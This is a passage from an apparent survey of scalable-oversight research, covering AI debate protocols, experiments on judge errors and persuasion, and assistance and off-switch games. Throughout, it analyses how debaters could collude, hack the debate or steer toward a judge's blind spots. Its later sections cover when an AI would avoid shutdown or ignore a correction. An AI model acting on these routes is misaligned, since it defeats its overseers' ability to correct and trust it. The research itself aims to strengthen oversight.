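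Small errors in such probabilities can add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore requires a *Lipschitz condition*, under which the probability of the conclusion changes by at most Kδ if no answer's probability changes by more than δ. The number of human judgements then grows with K², not with the length of the argument, but it can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step takes about twenty million judgements even when K is 1.

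Well-known protocols let a single untrusted prover convince a weak verifier, but they work on problems with an exact mathematical definition and fail for computations that consult a black box. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that they fail because a conclusion can depend on every one of many unpredictable answers from the black box, and a judge facing a single AI would have to check them all. A competing AI could point to the wrong one. The paper also shows that one AI is enough if the conclusion would stay the same when a small fraction of the answers were wrong, because the judge can then rely on spot checks.

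The strong guarantee of doubly-efficient debate covers only conclusions for which Alice can produce a complete argument that a patient human could have checked from beginning to end. An AI defending a large piece of software, for example, would have to document how and why every part of it works.

### Estimates in place of refutations

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* returns to splitting a claim step by step, but changes Bob's task. Alice divides the claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim until the judge settles the last one. Alice gets a larger reward for exposing a larger error.

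Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number has no factors and splits the possible factors into ten intervals, one of which contains a factor. If neither debater knows which one, Bob can give each interval a 10% chance of containing it. Alice can only guess too, so it will probably pick an interval without a factor, where Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. After that interval is split the same way, the error is about one point. Alice gains almost nothing from obfuscation, because Bob no longer has to locate the flaw.

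The proof shows that for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy whose estimates Alice cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice if each split produces few sub-claims, but the amount includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims. With ten sub-claims, that factor is about a billion. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by starting from uniform guesses and correcting them whenever Alice's strategy could detect an error. Nobody could run this procedure in practice, because each correction requires the right answers. The proof therefore establishes that a good strategy for Bob exists, but training would have to find it.

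Bob could also abuse the new role by casting vague doubt on a true claim. To prevent that, the theorem needs a condition on how much the conclusion depends on small errors about the sub-claims. An early version of the paper defined this condition with conditional probabilities, where the estimate for one sub-claim depends on the answers to others, and this caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now co-authors, found and fixed the error. The corrected definition, in the July 2026 version, uses the probability of each sub-claim on its own.

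For example, suppose a conclusion rests on ten sub-claims, all true and all necessary. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His estimates then imply that the conclusion is certainly false. They also imply that the tenth sub-claim is certainly false given that the first nine are true, which is the largest possible error. But Alice can challenge only one sub-claim, and Bob gives each one a 90% probability of being true, so the error she can expose is only ten points.

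Under the corrected definition, an argument is *ρ-stable* if the chance of reaching the wrong conclusion is at most ρε whenever the estimate for each sub-claim is off by at most ε. The argument with ten necessary sub-claims has ρ = 10. If a conclusion needs support from a majority of studies and two thirds support it, ρ is 4.

The payments rise by a factor of ρ each round, so that a debater cannot profit by being wrong early and right later. Suppose a true claim is split once and ρ = 4, so that the stakes are 1/16 on the opening estimate, 1/4 on the split and 1 on the judge's answer. If Bob opens with 60% instead of 100%, he gains 0.4/16, or 0.025. If he then estimates the sub-claims correctly, he loses 0.4/4, or 0.1, because those estimates are inconsistent with his opening one. If he instead adjusts them to match the 60%, stability means that at least one must be ten points off. Alice picks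 that one, and Bob loses 0.1 on the judge's answer. Either way, he ends up 0.075 worse off.

The resulting theorem assumes that, on all but a tiny share of questions, Alice can answer the sub-claims and the argument is stable. In equilibrium, Alice's answer is then right on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions, for a small ε that the designers choose. If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true claim, Alice loses. The protocol has to reject all unstable arguments because it has no way to separate the true ones from the false ones.

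### The price of a sensitive argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Alice again splits a claim into sub-claims, but also says which of them are true. Bob either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses at once, or picks a sub-claim at random by a fixed rule.

Their example is a claim that holds if a majority of the published papers in a field support it. Suppose the claim is false, but Alice lists 66 of the 99 papers as supporting it. At most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her listings are false, and checking one of the 66 at random has at least a 17/66 chance, or just over 1/4, of finding a false one. Bob doesn't need to know which papers Alice has misreported. If Alice had listed only 50 papers, one false listing could have reversed the majority, and a random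 check might have had only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The protocol rejects that argument as too sensitive, even if the claim is true.

Other rules for combining sub-claims require a more general measure, which Li and colleagues take from the study of query complexity. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, such that any set of sub-claims whose answers, if reversed, would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the *fractional block sensitivity*, also written ρ because it equals the stability constant of the earlier protocol. With 66 supporting papers out of 99, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9, and it approaches 4 as the number of papers grows at the same proportion. With 50 out of 99, each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

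Bob finds the weights by linear programming and picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all of her false answers would overturn it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1 out of ρ. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

The weights can differ. Suppose the conclusion also requires that a dataset used by all the papers is genuine. That premise gets a weight of 1, which raises ρ to about 4.9, and Bob checks it about one time in five. Chen and colleagues' condition excludes this argument, because one wrong answer about the dataset is enough to overturn the conclusion.

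Whether a given paper is sound may itself need an argument, so Alice splits the chosen sub-claim again, and so on down to some depth d, where the judge answers directly. If the original claim is false, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of keeping the debate on a false sub-claim, so one run has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching Alice. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that chance is at least 1/64, and 300 runs catch a false claim more than 99% of the time. Checking every sub-claim instead, with 99 at each split, would take 970,299 judgements.

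Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking questions. Their proof uses a sound argument in which every split has sensitivity at least ρ and all the final questions are different. A checker asks m of these questions, chosen however it likes. It follows from the linear program that there is a set of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion, and that the checker asks about at least one of them with probability at most m/ρᵈ. If exactly those answers were reversed, the conclusion would be false, but the checker would see no difference unless it asked about one of them. To be right 99% of the time whether or not they are reversed, it must ask at least 0.98ρᵈ questions, which is 63 when ρ = 4 and d = 3.

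This count includes Bob's questions as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the judge's share to a single question, but only by having the debaters work through the full argument. To beat the bound, a protocol would need to use some information about the inner structure of human judgement. Li and colleagues doubt that the classical methods could be adapted for this, since they would require something like reading the code that implements a person's judgement.

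### Guarantees that depend on the opponent

In the protocol by Li and colleagues, if Alice has a true claim and a stable argument for it, and can answer the sub-claims, Alice wins by playing honestly whatever Bob does. If the claim is false, Bob's honest strategy of sampling sub-claims catches it with at least the stated probability whatever Alice does. Li and colleagues describe honesty as a *dominant strategy* for both, meaning one that is best whatever the other side does. This is slightly too strong for a single run, since a Bob that knew which sub-claim was false would do better to pick it than to sample. With enough repetitions, Bob could gain almost nothing that way, and neither debater needs any beliefs about the other.

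Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee, based on a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player (here Alice) commits to a strategy and the other (Bob) sees it before responding. The theorem shows that Bob has a suitable strategy for each one Alice might use, but that strategy may do badly against a different Alice. The paper therefore recommends giving Bob several training updates for each one Alice receives. If Alice's behaviour shifts after training, the theorem does not guarantee that Bob's estimates will remain good enough.

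The earlier guarantee also holds only on average over a distribution of questions, so Alice could be wrong every time on some rare kind of question. The designers set the probabilities in that distribution by choosing the training questions, so a hospital whose patients differ from the training cases could see many more errors than 5ε. The newer protocol's guarantee holds for each question separately.

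### What the parties must still have in common

All these theorems treat the oracle's answers as true. If the judge would call a badly flawed paper sound, the paper counts as sound in the theorem, and a debater that says otherwise loses. Letting the oracle answer at random allows for variation between raters but not for errors that most of them share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong on some of the questions.

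The parties must also accept a rule for combining sub-claims before the debate starts. Suppose the rule is to follow the majority of papers, and 66 of the 99 papers support a drug. Bob has noticed that only 5 of the 20 randomised trials among the 99 support it, which many doctors would consider more important. He cannot win by pointing this out, because all of Alice's listings are true and the argument is stable. Barnes and Christiano's rules let a debater dispute whether the sub-claims support the conclusion, but the judge then needs an accepted way to settle that dispute too.

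The remaining assumption is that the debaters care only about winning. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable AIs with proper incentives, and that one of them must be truthful. In the theorems, truthfulness is supposed to follow from the incentives, since the truthful side can win. But the proofs don't establish that a debater will play to win. If one debater has other aims, what goes wrong depends on which debater it is.

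Suppose Alice falsely claims that one company's drug is the best treatment, and Bob also benefits if doctors prescribe it. Winning the debate is worth w to Bob, and having the judge accept the false claim is worth c. If Bob samples honestly and catches Alice with probability p, Bob can expect pw + (1 − p)c, compared with c for letting the claim through. Honest sampling is better for Bob only if w is greater than c, whatever p is, so making the argument less sensitive does not help. *Soundness*, the guarantee that false claims lose, therefore fails here. *Completeness*, the guarantee that an honest Alice with a true claim and a suitable argument can win, still holds because it covers every possible Bob.

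In the newest protocol, Bob only solves a linear program and draws a random number, so an ordinary program that the judge trusts could replace him. Soundness would then no longer depend on any AI's aims. A program like this couldn't replace Bob in the older protocols, because there he has to find a flaw or produce estimates that Alice cannot beat.

Soundness covers every strategy that Alice might use, including one chosen for reasons unrelated to the debate. But Alice's aims still matter, because completeness only guarantees that an honest Alice *can* win. If Alice benefits when doctors don't learn that a rival's drug is better, Alice can leave that claim unargued, or defend it with an argument that the protocol will reject as too sensitive. The judge is then protected from a false conclusion but doesn't learn the true one.

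If debaters care only about winning, no deal can benefit both, even over many debates. But if both also have outside aims, each might let the other's false claims pass in exchange for the same. Irving and colleagues worried about an extreme version, in which Alice hacks the debate system so that both debaters win forever. Bob could win by reporting the attempt, but he would have little reason to if the hack would benefit him too.

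## When the judge errs or starts from different beliefs

Even if the debaters care only about winning and play perfectly, the debate ends with a small question for a person to answer, and the theorems assume that the person answers it correctly. Some human mistakes are random, such as slips of attention. Others are systematic, meaning that the same person, and often most other people, would make them every time.

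### Why a few systematic errors can decide every debate

Adding judges can correct random errors. If each judge is right about a question 70% of the time and they err independently, a majority of five is right 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 is right 98%. Extra judges help much less if they share a misconception. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured this in juries of AI models. Jurors from the Qwen3 family made nearly the same mistakes, with error correlations above 0.94 on one benchmark. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B, going from one juror to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

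Suppose a debate can end in any of 1,000 final questions, and the judge is systematically wrong about ten of them. If the final question is chosen at random, the judge errs 1% of the time. But a debater who knows which ten they are and can steer the debate to one of them may win every time.

How easily a debater can do this depends on the protocol. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob picks sub-claims at random, but Alice still chooses the argument. In their example, only 49 of the 99 papers support the claim, and Alice had to list 17 others as well. If the judge would wrongly accept ten of these, repeated random checks will still catch the other seven. If Alice listed only those ten, she would avoid being caught, but the protocol would reject her argument as too sensitive. The rule against sensitive arguments therefore gives some protection against scattered systematic errors.

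It gives much less protection if the errors have a common cause. If all 17 papers use a statistical method that the judge wrongly trusts, that one misconception is enough for Alice to win. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that alignment research involves many tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The forum version warns that debate may fail on such tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

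### Letting a debater overrule the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 note from the UK AI Security Institute, allows the judge to be wrong on up to a fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which. Bob may replace the judge's answers on that fraction of questions with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, in equilibrium Alice wins exactly when some argument for the claim would survive any such set of errors.

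With 1,000 equally likely questions and ε = 1%, Bob may change ten answers. If 66 of the 99 papers support Alice's claim, 56 still do after Bob's changes, and Alice keeps her majority. If only 55 support it, 45 remain and Alice loses, although the claim is true.

The result depends heavily on which questions the fraction refers to. If it refers to the 100,000 questions that a hospital's staff might normally answer, Bob may change 1,000 answers. That is enough to reverse all 99 papers, so Alice can never win with an argument that rests on them. A reader raised this objection under the note, using the example of whether a computer program will ever halt. The answers relevant to any one program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob can change every one of them.

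The fraction could instead refer to the questions that trained debaters actually bring to the judge. Bob's allowance would then be smaller, but the judge's record on ordinary questions would give little evidence of whether ε was large enough. A judge who is wrong on 100 of the 100,000 ordinary questions has an error rate of 0.1%. If trained debaters always steer to one of those 100, the error rate in debates is 100%.

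Bob also needs a way to specify which answers to reject, since a full list would be far too long. The note suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. The copy starts from the same saved state each time, so it cannot change its choices to suit the debate, and the designers can test it on sample questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. But Bob would have to work out a great deal in advance, which the note says could be very hard.

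Another question under the note was how to choose ε without known right answers to compare with the judge's. One suggestion in reply was to have larger and more expert teams spend longer on a sample of the questions. Extra time does not always help, though. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, along with GPT-4's answers. After doing online research, they were more confident in the model's answers, even when the answers were wrong. A team that rechecks the judge should probably not see the AI's answer first. The other suggestion was to raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it a little. This would find about the largest ε at which debate is still useful, but it gives no reason to think that the judge's real error rate is below that ε.

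Designers who know where judges tend to go wrong can address those errors directly. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes modelling known cognitive biases and using the models in adversarial training, in which one debater learns to find weaknesses while the other stays fixed. Designers could also accept verdicts only on the kinds of questions they have tested judges on. Under that restriction, the AIs might know things that a debate could not establish.

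### A correct verdict for each judge

Two judges can both reason correctly and still disagree because they started from different beliefs. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model a debate in which the AIs take turns revealing true facts to a judge who has time for only a few. If the facts are independent pieces of evidence, the judge's final log-odds are the prior log-odds plus the strongest evidence one side can show, minus the strongest evidence the other can show.

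Suppose two doctors each judge a debate about whether a patient has tuberculosis. Before the debate, one puts the probability at 10% and the other at 1%. Each AI can present up to two findings. The AI arguing for tuberculosis has two, each nine times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. The other AI has only one useful finding, which is three times as likely in a patient without the disease as in one with it. Together, the findings multiply the odds of tuberculosis by 9 × 9 ÷ 3, or 27. The first doctor ends at 75% and the second at 21%.

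In this model, an AI earns more the closer its answer is to the judge's final belief. In the only equilibrium, both AIs therefore answer 75% when the first doctor judges and 21% when the second does, even though the patient and the evidence are the same. If the debate were longer and the AI arguing for tuberculosis had two more findings as strong as the first two, both doctors would end above 95%. Kovařík and Carey assume in their main results that the judge's prior matches the real frequencies, and they leave biased priors to future work.

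The protocols in the previous section don't include an explicit prior for the judge, but the judge's prior can still affect the answers to the final questions. A judge who expects a drug to work may consider 66 of the 99 papers sound and favourable, while a sceptical judge accepts only 40. A perfectly played debate would then lead the first judge to conclude that the drug works and the second that it doesn't. Both verdicts are correct in the theorem's sense because each follows from that judge's own answers, but a verdict is only as reliable about the drug itself as those answers are.

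A wrong prior can also let the last speaker win. Kovařík and Carey give an abstract example that applies equally well to a calculation whose result is right if it has an even number of sign errors. Suppose the judge gives each of ten lines a 1% chance of containing a sign error, but all ten contain one. Each time a debater points out an error, the judge switches sides with more than 90% confidence. If the debate stops before all ten lines have come up, the last speaker can win by choosing whether to point out one more. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether a debate's result changes a lot when the speakers swap places, because a result that does is probably not tracking the truth. This check would not detect the problem with the two doctors, because the order of independent findings makes no difference to either doctor.

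### Experiments with judges who disagree

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These participants acted as judges, assessing specific COVID-19 claims before and after hearing from GPT-4o. In a debate, two copies of the model argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In a *consultancy*, a single copy argued for one answer, and the assigned answer was right in half the sessions. They collected 448 sessions of each type. They also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

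*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 507 people and Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. About half the participants began with a false general belief about a technology, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. The researchers wrote the specific claims so that this belief would make the wrong answer more attractive.

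| Experiment | Judges | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Mainstream | Debate | 64% | 71% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Mainstream | Consultancy | 63% | 56% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sceptical | Debate | 62% | 69% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sceptical | Consultancy | 59% | 64% |
| Carro and colleagues | Mixed | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | Mixed | Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
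| Carro and colleagues | Mixed | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

Debate helped both groups in the COVID-19 experiment, although among sceptics its advantage over consultancy could be due to chance. But despite their opposed general views, the two groups were about equally accurate on the specific claims to begin with. Confidence seems to have mattered more. Judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer after 62% of debates if they were less than 40% confident, and after 33% if they were at least 70% confident. This fits the log-odds model, in which the same evidence is less likely to overturn a firmer belief.

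Debate did well in Carro and colleagues' experiment, which is a harder test of opposed beliefs, but the judges were still wrong 42% of the time after the debate. Combining their individual verdicts afterwards helped, but having them discuss the case with each other did not.

The results for AI judges were less encouraging. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91% to 93% when Carro and colleagues instructed it to hold the true general belief, but lowered it from 13% to 8% when they instructed it to hold the false one. Debates on the same topics moved the two sets of judges further apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved from 4% to 20% when given the false belief. An instruction to adopt a belief may not work like a real belief. Carro and colleagues also note that their prompt told the models to change their view if the arguments were good enough, and that some models may have treated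 the two instructions as contradictory.

Panels of seven AI judges also discussed the debates. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 17% of the time and a wrong one 9% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, they gave up a right answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time. A varied panel may therefore correct some errors that a uniform one would reinforce, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

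### Persuasion without an opponent

A debater could also win by being more persuasive than the evidence warrants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. Elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition, moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI moved it 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, AI raised donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

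The AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

These conversations were more like consultancies than debates, because nobody answered the AI. They show that an unaided judge is bad at rejecting false claims. A second, equally persuasive AI arguing the other side may cancel out the first one's skill, but the truth will have an advantage only if false claims are easier to refute than to defend, which Hackenburg and colleagues did not test. Limiting the length of each turn seems sensible, since a debater who can make 37 claims may leave an opponent no time to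 answer them all. The formal protocols go further by having the judge answer only one small question, which leaves less room for rhetoric, although a debater may still influence its wording.

### What an accuracy figure can test

Judges in these experiments read the arguments and ruled on the whole claim. Nobody split the claim into sub-claims under agreed rules or rejected arguments for being too sensitive. An accuracy of 58% therefore neither confirms nor refutes the theorems, which apply only if the judge answers the final questions correctly. Experiments can test that assumption, but measuring average accuracy is not enough, because a debater can exploit a single wrong answer. If a judge is wrong about ten of 1,000 questions, a test of 100 chosen at random will miss all ten about 35% of the time.

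Carro and colleagues also note that their debaters argued for assigned statements and could not search for claims that would fool the judge, as debaters trained against a judge can. According to them, a 2026 experiment by Wells and others found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Also in 2026, Kenton and others found that debate training reduced this exploitation compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

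A more direct test would be to train the debaters first, record the final questions they bring to the judge, and have independent experts answer a sample of them. The note on systematic errors points out that designers can always observe these questions. The designers would have to repeat the test after any further training, since the debaters might learn to steer the debate towards different questions.

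## What cooperative games assume: one reward and one prior over it

Unlike debate, assistance games need no correct judge, because nobody gives a verdict and the AI has the same goal as the human. But the theorems assume this shared goal and, in most cases, a common prior over what it might be.

### Two players, one planner

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build the game from these parts:

- a set S of world states, which both players observe;
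- a set of actions for the human and another for the AI;
- a rule giving the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, of which only the human sees the true one, θ;
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and θ, and which both players receive;
- a distribution P₀ over the first state and θ, which both players know;
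- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a state and θ drawn from P₀. In every round the players act and receive the same reward, and the game moves to a new state. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards under P₀.

Planning for two players with different information is usually extremely hard, because each must allow for everything the other may have seen. Here the only private fact is θ, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator who doesn't know θ. In each round the coordinator gives the AI an action and gives the human a rule for choosing one. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states that this rule assigns a human action to every possible θ. The coordinator sees the human's action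 and updates its probabilities for θ by Bayes's rule.

This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard planning problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state of the world. Its hidden states are pairs of a world state and a θ, so there are only |S| × |Θ| of them. For every pair of strategies in the game, the coordinator has a plan that earns the same reward, so the best plan gives a best pair. The AI can therefore play optimally using only the current state and its current probabilities for θ. The problem can still be large. With three human actions and ten values of θ, the coordinator must choose among 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules in each round. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but it too draws the goal from a fixed initial distribution.

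The shared goal gives the coordinator a single number to maximise. If the human and the AI had different rewards, a plan that was good for one might be bad for the other, and either might do better by departing from it. The coordinator averages over the common prior, P₀, and the human also needs it to know what the AI currently believes, because that depends on what the AI believed at the start. Nayebi's framework, presented as a generalisation of assistance games, drops both assumptions.

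The paperclip game from the opening section shows how the pair of strategies works. A human who ignored the AI would make two staples whenever θ was below 1/2. In the equilibrium that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute, the human makes one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.446 and 0.554). Two staples, followed by ninety more from the AI, are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each, followed by fifty of each, is worth 51. The lower limit, θ = 41/92, is where these totals are equal. At θ = 0.49, making one of each lowers the value of the human's own output by 0.02 and raises the value of the AI's output by 4.1.

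This equilibrium hardly depends on the AI's prior. If the AI sees the human choose one of each, it knows that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, and fifty of each is the best response for any expected value of θ in that range. But the AI has to know which rule the human is following.

### An AI that lets itself be switched off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses an assistance game to study whether an AI would let a human turn it off. The AI is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to approve it or switch the AI off. Only the human knows U.

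An AI that believes U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4 expects 2 from acting. If it defers, the human will approve the action when it is worth +10 and block it when it is worth −10, so the AI expects 0.6 × 10, or 6. The gain of 4 is the expected harm that the human would prevent. More generally, the gain over the AI's best alternative is the smaller of the expected benefit from cases where U is positive and the expected harm from cases where it is negative. Neither can be below zero, so a rational human never gives the AI a reason to disable the switch. An AI that is 99% sure of +10 still expects slightly more from deferring (9.9) than from acting (9.8).

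The theorem does not need a common prior. A doctor who has yet to examine the patient might give −10 a probability of 0.9, but will know the answer by the time the AI asks. Before the examination, the doctor expects only 1 from deference while the AI expects 6, but both prefer deference to the alternatives.

An AI that is certain acting is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human, because it expects 10 either way. If the human ever errs, the AI expects less than 10 from deferring, so it acts. The doctor values acting at −8 and deferring at about 1.

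Small conflicts of interest need not change the result. Suppose the AI also receives a private bonus b whenever the action goes ahead. The human's veto matters to the AI only when U = −10, where acting would give it −10 + b. As long as b is below 10, it still prefers to defer. If the possible harm were only 1, a bonus of 2 would make it act instead of deferring.

The gain from deferring can be very small. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The assistant thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90. It expects 40 from booking at once and 40.5 from asking Alice first. If asking reduced the payoff by more than 0.5, it would not ask. It would also do better not to ask if it misheard her answer more than about 1.2% of the time.

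Neth adds that the theorem assumes an AI that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update by Bayes's rule. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid asking, since an answer could mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real AI should have some doubt that it will update correctly.

### Humans who make mistakes

If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, an AI that gives +10 a probability p of at least 1/2 expects 10(p − e) from deferring and 10(2p − 1) from acting. It defers only if e is less than 1 − p, that is, if the human is less likely to be wrong than the AI. An AI that is 60% sure defers if the human's error rate is below 40%, but one that is 99% sure defers only if it is below 1%. Sometimes we want the AI not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking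 an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

People tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In a common model of this, the human approves the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more erratic choices. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that if the AI's belief about U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the AI defers exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

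Their proof for positive μ starts from the fact that waiting changes the outcome only when the human rejects the action. The gain over acting is therefore the average of −U times the probability of rejection. That probability is e^(−U/2β) / (e^(U/2β) + e^(−U/2β)). Multiplying a normal density by e^(−U/2β) gives, up to a constant factor, another normal density whose mean is lower by σ²/(2β). The remaining factor, −U/(e^(U/2β) + e^(−U/2β)), has opposite values at U and −U, so the gain is zero when the lowered mean is zero and positive when that mean is negative.

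With σ = 10 and β = 5, the limit is 10. An AI with a mean of 8 defers, and would still defer if it overestimated the mean by 2. Overconfidence matters more because σ is squared. If the AI took σ to be 5, the limit would fall to 2.5 and it would act. Designers could make an AI more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that this lowers its value to the human, more so when the AI has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

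The AI also needs the right model of the human's mistakes, since behaviour alone may not separate people's values from their mistakes. In the last example, an AI that assumed β was 10 instead of 5 would have a limit of 5 and would stop deferring. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that an AI using a maximum-likelihood estimate of the human's values takes the same actions even if it is wrong about how rational the human is, whereas an AI using the optimal strategy does not. It also found that an AI obeys too little if its model leaves out something the human cares about, and obeys more if its model includes irrelevant features. The paper recommends erring on the side of obedience for now.

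*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that an earlier Bayesian version of the game gave the AI no way to learn the human's preferences. The paper models the human as a sender with limited rationality, and the AI learns about those preferences from the human's messages.

### When the AI's model leaves out the truth

Carey (2017) asked what happens if a programmer makes a mistake in the AI's reward function (*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*). In Carey's example, a risky plan is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe plan is worth 1. The human knows θ and recommends a plan. One AI in ten has a sign error and values the risky plan at 2 + 52θ instead.

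The faulty AI values the risky plan at either 2 or 54, so it prefers that plan whatever the human recommends. Ordering it to shut down doesn't help, because the AI treats the order only as evidence about θ, and under its formula shutting down is never the best choice, whatever θ is. The human loses 50 in the one game in twenty where the AI is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the average by 2.5. The human gains at most 2 in any other game, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

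Carey compares this with an AI that has a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown orders. The human can recommend the safe plan and order a shutdown if the AI ignores the recommendation. This earns 1 with a working AI and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty AI will avoid the states in which the shutdown button works if it can, and the loss then returns. Giving an AI a large reward for shutting down makes the working ones shut down too, so they achieve nothing. Carey also tried giving it a reward equal to what it would otherwise have expected to earn once it reached the button. The AI then accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its total reward, but it still avoids the button when that would slightly increase the total.

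One response is to have the AI test its own model. In a proposal by Milli and others, the AI obeys for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts the human's orders. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying permanently. Carey objects that an AI can pass this test even though its model has a harmful error. Suppose the AI cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. As long as the human chooses the good one, the AI predicts the human perfectly, so it passes the test and then does the bad one forever.

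Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, combined with an AI that has no incentive to remove it. The module would have to work, but the prior and reward function wouldn't also have to be correct. *Human Control* (2023) instead lists conditions under which an assistance-game AI shuts down when it should. Two of the conditions are that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the AI knows what the human has observed.

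### How far off the prior can be

Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same kind of failure as a wrong reward function. In that example, though, the prior would have to be very wrong. Suppose the AI has the correct formula and the human recommends the wrong plan once in 200 times. A recommendation of the safe plan then multiplies the AI's odds that θ is 1 by 199. The safe plan is better if the probability that θ is 1 exceeds 1/52. The correct prior probability that θ is 1 is one half, but the AI would follow the recommendation unless its own prior was below about one in 10,000.

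A smaller error in the robot's prior is enough to mislead it when the human's actions give less evidence about the goal. In the example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked and two remain. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. A human working alone would have to start at the side for the first shape but could start in either place for the second. A block at the side therefore only doubles the robot's odds on the first shape. If the robot's prior for that shape was below 1/3, it still assigns the second shape a higher probability and will build it whatever the human does.

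Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac propose a robot that expects the human to be teaching it. A human who wanted the second shape would start on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. The human can now correct a robot with any prior strictly between 0 and 1, provided the human almost never errs. If the human misused this code once in a hundred times, a block at the side would multiply the odds of the first shape by 99, and the correction would work for any prior above 1%.

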